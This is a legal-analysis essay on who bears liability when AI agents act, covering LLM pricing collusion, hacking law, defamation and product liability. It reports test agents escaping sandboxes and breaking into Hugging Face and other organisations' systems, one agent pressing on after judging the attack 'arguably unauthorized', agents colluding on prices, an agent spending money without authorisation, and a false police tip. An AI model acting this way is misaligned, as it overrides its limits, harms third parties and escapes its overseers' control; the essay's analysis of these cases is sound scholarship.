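Prices also stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a simpler learning algorithm that did not respond to its attempts to keep prices stable. These results make widespread collusion in crowded markets look less likely. They are less reassuring about markets with two or three large sellers, especially if those sellers give similar instructions to similar models.

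Fish and colleagues had found that telling agents to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference to prices. This does not really conflict with the results for short-sighted agents, because preferring earlier profit is much milder than ignoring the future. When they gave the competitors different prompts, both agents still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the prompt about lower prices earned more. A firm facing a high-priced competitor would therefore have a reason to switch to that prompt, which could gradually bring prices down.

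*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reproduced the effect of the two prompts on another DeepSeek model, although prices were further from the monopoly level. Warnings in the prompt worked less well than expected damages or the entry of a new competitor, so a company that only tells its agent not to collude may have a weak safeguard. Lee and Park tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) and found that reading an agent's stated reasoning is not a sufficient check either.

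All these markets are simple. The researchers set the demand, and most of the experiments had a fixed number of sellers. Some evidence about older pricing software comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it.

Agents that can message each other may do more than respond to prices. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents used messages to collude. Agents also coordinated prices in a 2026 NYU simulation. Under US electronic-transactions law, two programs can make a contract without anyone knowing, so a civil court might decide that they can make a price-fixing agreement in the same way. No court seems to have ruled on this. A criminal case would be harder, because Glad's account of intent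 covers a manager who knowingly uses agents to coordinate, but not one who doesn't know they are coordinating.

### Laws about shared algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitor data. Alston & Bird (2025) note that public competitor data counts. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

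Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that the main ban may not cover anything that was previously legal, since it still requires a conspiracy. The change to the first stage of a lawsuit is probably more important. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility of independent action. More plaintiffs should therefore get far enough to obtain the defendants' internal documents.

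An earlier draft went much further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have made liability for using a common pricing algorithm depend on what the user "knows or should know" about it. A plaintiff could then have relied on the user's constructive knowledge of how the software worked instead of proving a meeting of minds.

New York's law is closer to that draft, but it covers only residential rents, as Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763*. Landlords break the law if they knowingly, or with reckless disregard, set rents using recommendations from software that gathers and analyses data from several landlords. The state must therefore prove what a landlord knew or ignored about the software, which is much easier than proving what competing landlords understood between themselves.

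### Should the law ban outcomes or tools?

In the refund and trading examples, a manager who discovered what the agent was doing and left it running was in serious legal trouble. A manager who discovers why a pricing agent has settled on a high price is usually safe, because that knowledge does not amount to an agreement without some understanding with the competitor. The petrol station owner, who also knows why prices are high, is in the same position.

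The case for banning inflated prices even without an agreement is that customers pay the same whether people agreed on the price or software learned it. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should measure prices, because nobody can reliably observe how a model chose them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* takes the opposite view, that automating a lawful business practice does not make it unlawful. That view is persuasive when software only does a manager's arithmetic faster, but less so if the software keeps prices high in markets where human managers would have started undercutting each other.

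But an outcome ban would be hard to enforce. Fish and colleagues knew the competitive price because they had chosen the demand formula. A regulator would have to estimate it from costs and sales, and a seller may charge more because its product is popular or its costs have risen. Damages based on an uncertain estimate could also discourage firms from using software that lowers prices.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should instead prohibit pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, such as punishing a competitor for cutting its price. Ordinary competition can look very similar, though. In the higher-priced runs of Fish's experiment, when one agent cut its price by ten cents, the other cut its own by about one cent in the next round. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with punishment, but a seller thinking only of today's profit would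 also lower its price, because some of its customers would have left for the cheaper product.

A better test, as with a trading agent, would be to run a copy of the pricing agent in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price and observe what follows. If the agent cuts its own price by more than it needs to win customers back, and both prices then return to their old level, that looks like punishment. But small changes to a prompt can greatly change prices, so a firm could pass the test and then change its agent's behaviour by adding one sentence to the prompt.

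Rules against pooling confidential data are much easier to apply, because an investigator can check what data went into a system and who received its recommendations. Competitors also rarely need each other's private data to set their own prices. The RealPage settlement and New York's law both restrict this kind of pooling. Such rules would not affect the agents in Fish's experiment, which kept prices high using only their own sales records and public prices.

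## Who has the intent when an AI agent enters a computer without permission?

Pricing agents can keep prices high without anyone committing an offence. Breaking into a stranger's computer, however, is clearly an offence when a person does it on purpose. When an AI agent does it, the difficulty is finding a person who meant it to happen. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had told them to. In August, a US appeals court ruled on whether the company behind an AI shopping agent was breaking into Amazon's computers.

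### What the hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Its broadest provision prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation one has, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer", which now means almost any computer connected to the internet. The government can prosecute violations, and a victim can sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The provision has the same meaning in both kinds of case, so when a court reads it broadly in a company's lawsuit, more conduct also becomes criminal.

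In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he had permission to search. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted parts for a bad reason.

For AI agents, the important word in the law is "intentionally". Congress substituted it for "knowingly", the word in the 1984 version, so that people who entered a system by mistake or through carelessness would not be guilty. The Senate committee explained that the entry had to be the person's conscious objective, which corresponds to purpose, the highest level of fault in the *Model Penal Code*. A company that ignores a serious risk that its agent will break into a system is reckless, which is not enough to make it guilty.

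### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. All requests to Amazon come from the user's browser.

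Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter also failed, and Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

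Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out Perplexity's two main arguments on appeal. Perplexity said that its computers had never entered Amazon's, and that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the users, because the Assistant only did what they asked. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then goes in. Stockopedia reports that he said much of the case depended on "the proper analogy".

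On 4 August the judges threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith decided the case on access, so he did not have to decide whose intent counted. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a company, but Smith held that it did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

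Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures brought people's social-media accounts together on one site, and its users let it log in to Facebook for them. Power carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the Ninth Circuit held that its access was unauthorised from then on, even though the users had consented. Amazon had sent Perplexity a similar letter. But the judges in *Power Ventures* had concentrated on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's computers. Smith found that this assumption did not hold in Perplexity's case. He also considered *BrandTotal*, which concerned a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's machine. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but the company's servers did not contact the website's servers in either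 case.

Much therefore depends on where the requests come from. If Perplexity had run the same browser on its own servers, users would have noticed little difference, but *Power Ventures* would have been much harder to distinguish. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites. This advice is sensible, but where a browser runs is almost no evidence of what anyone intended.

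Smith had a better reason for caution in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might have made ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. Smith is less convincing on the parallel claim under California law. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the California statute also covers a person who causes unauthorised access. Smith held that this person was again the user, although Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant on each page.

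The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", Smith wrote, and he limited the holding to access under the Act and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and he confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, he decided only whether Amazon was likely to win.

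On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If the allegedly misleading statement is that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the August ruling could lose its main factual support.

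The users are probably not liable under the Act, because the Amazon accounts they meant to visit were their own. Using a forbidden agent there may breach their contract with Amazon, but after *Van Buren* that is unlikely to be hacking, although the Supreme Court left open whether contract terms can ever put part of a computer off limits. This assumes that the Assistant goes where its user sends it. If an agent goes somewhere its user never mentioned, it is much less natural to say that "it is the user who accesses" the computer.

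### What OpenAI and Anthropic told their agents, and what staff knew

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text as proof. The agents were prompted to carry out "advanced exploitation", and OpenAI had left off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access.

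The agents got out anyway, and between 10 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Their reasoning traces, the text that models write while working on a task, show that some considered whether this was allowed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another noted that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

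The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives most of this chronology of what staff knew:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
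| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise of an internal service and took the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed with new restrictions |
| 17 July | A day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity. They stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

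The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board on 5 July, although the people who responded on 27 June had identified it. OpenAI has an interest in showing that nobody meant this to happen. But its report includes the 27 June decision, which reflects badly on the company, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. This happened in six runs, and in each the model had been assigned a hacking exercise, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). The models' instructions said the environment was simulated and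 had no internet access, which was wrong because an outside company's test environment had been misconfigured. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July and suspended all its cyber tests the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

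### Applying the Act to each possible defendant

The agents cannot be defendants, since "whoever" does not include a tool. The companies can be, and they could not easily use Perplexity's defence. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and its agents were running on its own research systems. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was using it. A court could well find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but it would still have to decide whether anyone did so intentionally, a question Smith avoided.

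The OpenAI employees who set up the test wanted their agents to break into a target built for that purpose. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from the intended target to the actual victim, so a gunman who tries to kill one person and kills another instead is guilty of murder. But the intention has to be a guilty one, and OpenAI had every right to attack its own test machines, so a prosecutor could not use this rule to carry the employees' intention over to Hugging Face. The employees were more like people at a shooting range whose bullet hits someone beyond the fence. They may have been careless or even reckless about containing the agents, but they did not intend a break-in at Hugging Face.

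The on-call staff of 27 June are in a worse position, because they knew that agents were moving around OpenAI's network in ways nobody had planned. But the network was OpenAI's own, and there is no sign that they expected an attack on another company. Their advice to let the run continue may have been a serious misjudgement, but it is not evidence that they wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

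Under respondeat superior, a prosecutor can attribute the required intent to OpenAI only if some employee had it. The approach in *Bank of New England* would help a little, because it combines what different employees knew. The team in May, the responders in June and the leaders in July each knew something different, and together they knew that agents had repeatedly evaded restrictions, reached the internet and taken over an internal service. That is strong evidence of a known risk, but the Act requires an intention to enter, and nobody at OpenAI had that intention.

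The case against Anthropic is weaker still. Its staff believed the environment was closed, and whoever misconfigured it made the kind of mistake that Congress meant to exclude in 1986. The UK institute did intend its agent to use computers on the internet, but a prosecutor applying American law would also have to show that the institute meant the agent to use them without permission. That would depend mainly on the instructions the institute gave.

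If a court treated the agents as employees, the OpenAI agent that wrote "arguably unauthorized" and carried on would look like an employee who knew it might lack permission. Anthropic could argue that a Claude model that took a real system for a simulated one had made a mistake of fact. But the Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool leaves little room for treating agents as employees under the Act.

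### A program that chose its own victims

In one early case, a program also entered computers no person had selected. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to show how poor security was, and designed the program to spread widely without attracting attention. But he underestimated how fast it would copy itself, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

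Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York held that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access. Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers without permission, which was enough to convict him even though he had not meant to disable them. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but someone who intentionally breaks into a computer can still be guilty of causing damage they did not intend.

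The decision rules out some excuses that users of AI agents might try. If a user tells an agent to get into a competitor's network and copy its price list, it doesn't matter that the agent chose the method or accidentally wiped a server in the process. It probably also doesn't matter if the user let the agent pick the competitor, since Morris could not have listed the computers his program would reach.

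*Morris* does not help a prosecutor against OpenAI, though. Morris did not intend the damage, but he released his program on purpose and intended the entry. OpenAI did not intend the entry and had tried to confine its agents to a sandbox. A sandbox is fairly good evidence that its owner did not want the agents to leave, but that evidence becomes weaker each time the owner learns that agents can get out.

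### Is nobody liable if nobody meant it?

Under the Act, probably nobody is liable for the July incidents. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, was too pessimistic on this point in writing that no one can yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent hacks a company. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI in negligence, and the decision of 27 June would be important evidence. The main obstacle might be that American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. A claim for trespass to Hugging Face's computers would meet the same problem as a claim under the Act, because that tort also requires intentional interference.

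The gap could be wider for consumer agents. Suppose someone asks an agent in their browser to find the cheapest water pump. The agent finds a leaked password for a wholesaler's trade site, logs in and reports the trade price. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the developer did not access the wholesaler's computer if the developer's servers only sent instructions to the user's machine. The user did, but without knowing it. Neither party then has both the access and the intent that the offence requires, and the developer might avoid a civil claim under the Act even if it knew that its agent did this regularly.

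In that last case, a prosecutor could also use a federal criminal law that treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit a forbidden act as if they had done it themselves, even if the other person is innocent. A developer that built an agent to use leaked passwords could be guilty on that basis, but probably not one that merely failed to stop its agent from using them.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. He writes that the provider becomes the one who acts at some "undefined and currently invisible line". The pump agent would be a good place to draw that line, because the developer's system chose to break in while carrying out the user's errand.

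### Carrying on after a first incident

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that something had taken over an internal service. The restart is probably the most damaging fact in a negligence claim, and it might support a finding of recklessness. It does not establish intent, because staff had removed credentials and blocked the routes they knew about, which suggests they wanted to prevent another escape.

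The answer would change if they had known about Hugging Face. Suppose Hugging Face had telephoned on 11 July to say that OpenAI's agents were in its systems, and a manager had let the test run for two more days to see how far they would get. The access would then clearly have been unauthorised, because *Power Ventures* treated access after a clear objection as unauthorised. The manager would also have known that the agents were almost certain to carry on, and would have kept them running because the result was useful. A jury could reasonably infer that the manager had come to want the break-in, just as it could infer that a fund manager who leaves a spoofing agent running for the profit wants the spoofing. Both the manager and the company would then be guilty.

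A company that knows only a failure rate is harder to classify. Anthropic found problems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If it repeated those runs without changing anything, it could expect about six more problems, and some agent would almost certainly enter an organisation's computers. The company would expect this but not want it. Because the Act requires the entry to be the company's purpose, even near-certainty would probably not be enough for a conviction, though a statute that covered recklessness would almost certainly apply.

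## What must a provider have known when its AI system says something false or dangerous?

A company that knows only how often its agents misbehave would probably not be liable under the American hacking statute, which requires purpose. Defamation law, which compensates people for false statements that damage their reputations, often requires much less. Every provider (here, a company that offers an AI system to the public) knows that its system sometimes makes things up. It is harder to determine what the provider knew, or should have known, about a particular falsehood.

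### Negligence and actual malice

The US Supreme Court has set minimum standards of fault for defamation because the First Amendment protects speech. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure, such as a politician or celebrity, has to prove "actual malice", which *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) defined as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Spite is not required. A newspaper that skips an obvious check may be negligent, but it is reckless only if somebody there seriously doubted the story and ran it anyway. The plaintiff must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

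If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, cites the rule that the state of mind must be "brought home" to those people. This rules out the approach in *Bank of New England*, where the court added up what different employees knew. At a newspaper, the responsible people are usually a reporter and an editor. It is much less clear who they are when a language model writes the statement.

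### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, as the ABA Journal reports, and did not believe the answer. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

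Cason gave three reasons, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). She held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts", partly because of the warnings. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters could not recover damages.

Walters could not prove even negligence. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, attributes this to OpenAI's industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and its warnings that errors still happen. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that because he couldn't prove negligence, he also failed this stricter test. He had argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could invent things and marketed it as a research tool anyway. But Cason, in a passage Adams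 quotes, found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer "would probably be false".

The ruling on actual malice seems right. A librarian can know that some books on the shelves must contain libels without knowing that any particular book does. The ruling on negligence is easier to attack, because a company can lead its industry and still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although hardly any tugs carried them. A plaintiff who could point to an affordable check that OpenAI had skipped might do better than Walters, who did not rebut OpenAI's expert evidence. The decision also does not bind other courts.

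### How a complaint changes what the provider knows

The security expert Bruce Schneier estimates in *AI and Liability* (2026) that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, contain 16,000 errors every second. This is probably too high, because he applied a 10% error rate to all Google searches, and many searches produce no overview. But even at 1,600 errors per second, Google could be sure that some overviews were defamatory without knowing of any specific one.

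Suppose a dentist writes to Google that an AI overview falsely claims she lost her licence, and encloses her entry in the official register. Whoever reads the letter knows what the statement is and has good reason to think it false. If the claim still appears a month later, that person can't call it one unknown error among billions.

The letter proves actual malice only if it identifies the falsehood and reaches someone responsible for the overviews who can act but leaves it up. Because a language model writes a new answer each time, the next overview may make a claim that the dentist's letter did not mention, such as that she was convicted of fraud. But an employee who knows that the system has already invented five accusations against her should expect that a sixth "would probably be false", in Cason's words. Repeated complaints about false claims against one person could therefore establish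 knowledge that a general error rate does not.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is making roughly this argument against Google. He alleges that in December 2023 he complained on X about falsehoods from Bard, then Google's chatbot, and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters he sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 answers that Google's AI gave after those letters, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

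On 24 July 2026 Adams, a Delaware trial judge, refused to dismiss the case. At this stage Starbuck only had to show that he could conceivably win if his allegations were true. Adams had not seen the letters, but thought it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and reached the right people, who did nothing. Google objected that a legal department does not control what an AI system writes. Adams was not convinced that the department had no part in policing the answers, and left the point until both sides have exchanged evidence. If letters to the lawyers never counted, a company could avoid knowledge by not passing complaints on, although doing that deliberately would look like wilful blindness.

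Starbuck also relies on statements by Google's AI that it had been deliberately engineered to damage him and had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams let these allegations stand for now, but the letters are much better evidence. The AI's statements will probably carry little weight at trial, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record can also make up claims about its own design and use.

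Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, probably has a lower standard to meet because it does not appear to be a public figure, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), alleges that in September 2024 its staff found an overview saying that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but none of the four linked sources supported the claim about Wolf River. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. Users saw the note "Generative AI is experimental" only if they clicked "Show more".

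The complaint's account of the facts does not mention any warning to Google before the lawsuit, but Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that Wolf River had tried Google's correction tools without success. Google had notice at the latest when it received the lawsuit in March 2025. It says it "acted quickly to fix it", but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search still produced the claim on 11 November. If Wolf River can prove that, Google will need to explain what it did in those eight months. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, and the ruling did not address whether Google was at fault.

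Wolf River may not need to prove notice. Under a negligence standard, a jury could ask why Google did not automatically compare a serious accusation with the pages the overview cited.

### Google's own words

Judges in Munich took a similar view of what Google could have checked, in a case with much the same facts. Two German publishing companies found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam". That search produced an overview that began "Yes" and accused them of dubious business practices. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about other businesses, which did not mention the publishers. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

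German courts hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. Google argued that its AI overviews deserved the same protection. The judges disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. They treated the accusations as Google's own statements, since Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. German law does not require fault for an order to stop, so the publishers did not have to prove what anyone at Google knew.

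The Munich judges rejected Google's further argument that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, although similar reasoning helped OpenAI in *Walters*. Publishers are liable for false headlines even if the article corrects them, and the judges thought a summary that everyone had to check would not be very useful.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The journalist in *Walters* had seen warnings, whereas the Munich judges found no sign in the overview itself that it was unreliable. Walters also sought damages. German law normally requires intent or negligence for damages, so what Google knew or should have known would matter if the publishers claimed for their losses.

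The judges also considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint. They did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained on 2 February, by email and through Google's online form. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and a search eight days later produced a similar overview. Google plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Given the complaints, a higher court could uphold the order on the narrower ground that Google had notice.

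### When staff flag a dangerous user

Providers also scan conversations for signs of violence, and employees review some of what the software flags. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia after flagging violent conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged the ban, and that it considered telling the police but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Victims' families have sued, alleging that OpenAI knew the user was planning an attack. Their claim about what OpenAI's staff understood from the conversations remains an allegation.

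A flag by itself may be only weak evidence that a user will attack someone. If a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year and five of those users later attack someone, each flagged user has a one in 2,000 chance of being an attacker. An employee who sees only the flag does not know that an attack is coming, but would know far more after reading a message that names a school and a date. A court would need to know what the employee read, as it would with the dentist's letter.

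Even an employee who knew of the danger might have had no legal duty to act, because North American courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A provider's relationship with its users is much more distant than a therapist's, although its decision to review and ban an account makes the comparison more plausible. (Some plaintiffs avoid the question of knowledge by suing over chatbots as defective products.)

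Criminal liability is harder to establish. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave before a fatal shooting at Florida State University. Aiding a crime generally requires wanting it to succeed, so an employee who never read the conversation could not be guilty of aiding the shooting, and one who read it and did nothing probably would not be either.

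### A fake tip to the police

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this warning to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had given police a false tip during a test. False-report offences usually require knowledge. The *Model Penal Code*, for example, makes it an offence to report an incident to the police "knowing that it did not occur".

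Tests often use made-up events. Suppose testers invent a fraud at an imaginary company, and the agent reports it through an online form that turns out to reach a real police force. The testers know there was no fraud, but they don't know that the agent is reporting one. The agent sent the report, but it may have processed the fraud as real. A person who is deceived into reporting a crime commits no offence.

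A prosecutor might try to combine the two by arguing that, if the agent is a tool, the report is the company's act, and that the company's staff knew the fraud was invented. But the Code also requires people to be aware of what they are doing, and nobody at the company was aware of making a report. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". Ayres and Balkin would judge companies against objective standards of behaviour, so that nobody would have to prove a guilty mind.

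If the testers learned about the first tip from the logs and ran the same test again with the form still connected, they would be practically certain that another false report would reach the police. The Code treats that certainty as knowledge, so the testers could be guilty of making the second report even if they had hoped the agent would not send it.

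## When can a company be liable without knowing or intending anything?

The testers are not guilty of making the first false report because the offence requires knowledge. But if an agent injures someone or damages their property, the victim may be able to sue under product liability law, which depends mainly on whether the product was defective. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that vicarious liability requires a tort (a civil wrong) by the employee. Product liability has no such requirement, so nobody has to decide whether an AI agent can commit a tort.

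### Manufacturing, design and warnings

American courts recognise three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute set out in a 1998 restatement:

- **Manufacturing:** the product departs from its intended design, like a kettle that leaves the factory with a loose wire.
- **Design:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
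- **Warnings:** reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a loose wire, even if it took every possible care. But manufacturing claims rarely suit software, because every copy is the same. This is probably true even when an agent breaks its own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent someone's money without authorisation. If OpenAI meant Operator to ask before every purchase, the user could argue that this purchase departed from the intended design. OpenAI could answer that every copy of the model had the same tendency to buy without asking, and a court would probably then treat the failure as a design problem.

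To see how the design test works, suppose a company sells an agent that controls household heating. A homeowner tells it to cut the gas bill by a fifth. In January the agent reads in the family's calendar that they have gone skiing and turns the heating off completely. The pipes freeze and burst, which nobody at the company had imagined could happen.

The homeowner has to propose a better design, such as a fixed rule outside the model that keeps the house above 8°C. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers, and ten of them suffer burst pipes each winter, at $15,000 each. If the rule costs 50 cents a home and prevents nine of the ten accidents, the company could have avoided $135,000 of damage for $50,000, so leaving the rule out looks unreasonable. Having a person approve every change might prevent all ten accidents, but at $20 a home it would cost $2 million to avoid $150,000 of damage,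 so a court would be unlikely to expect it.

Some states instead test whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The homeowner should win easily under that test, since ordinary consumers don't expect a heating control to freeze the house.

The design test is much harder to use against the model itself. The homeowner would have to show that different training would have produced a safer model that was still useful, which would require expert witnesses and the developer's test results. A change that fixes one behaviour may also make others worse. Claimants will therefore probably focus on the safeguards around the model, such as spending limits, confirmation steps and restrictions on what the agent can control.

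Product liability also leaves out most of the harms discussed so far. American courts generally don't allow product claims for purely financial loss, so customers who lost a refund or tenants who paid too much rent would need a different kind of claim.

### Is an AI system a product?

Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable because product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it.

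A chatbot company can make a similar argument about its chatbot's answers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

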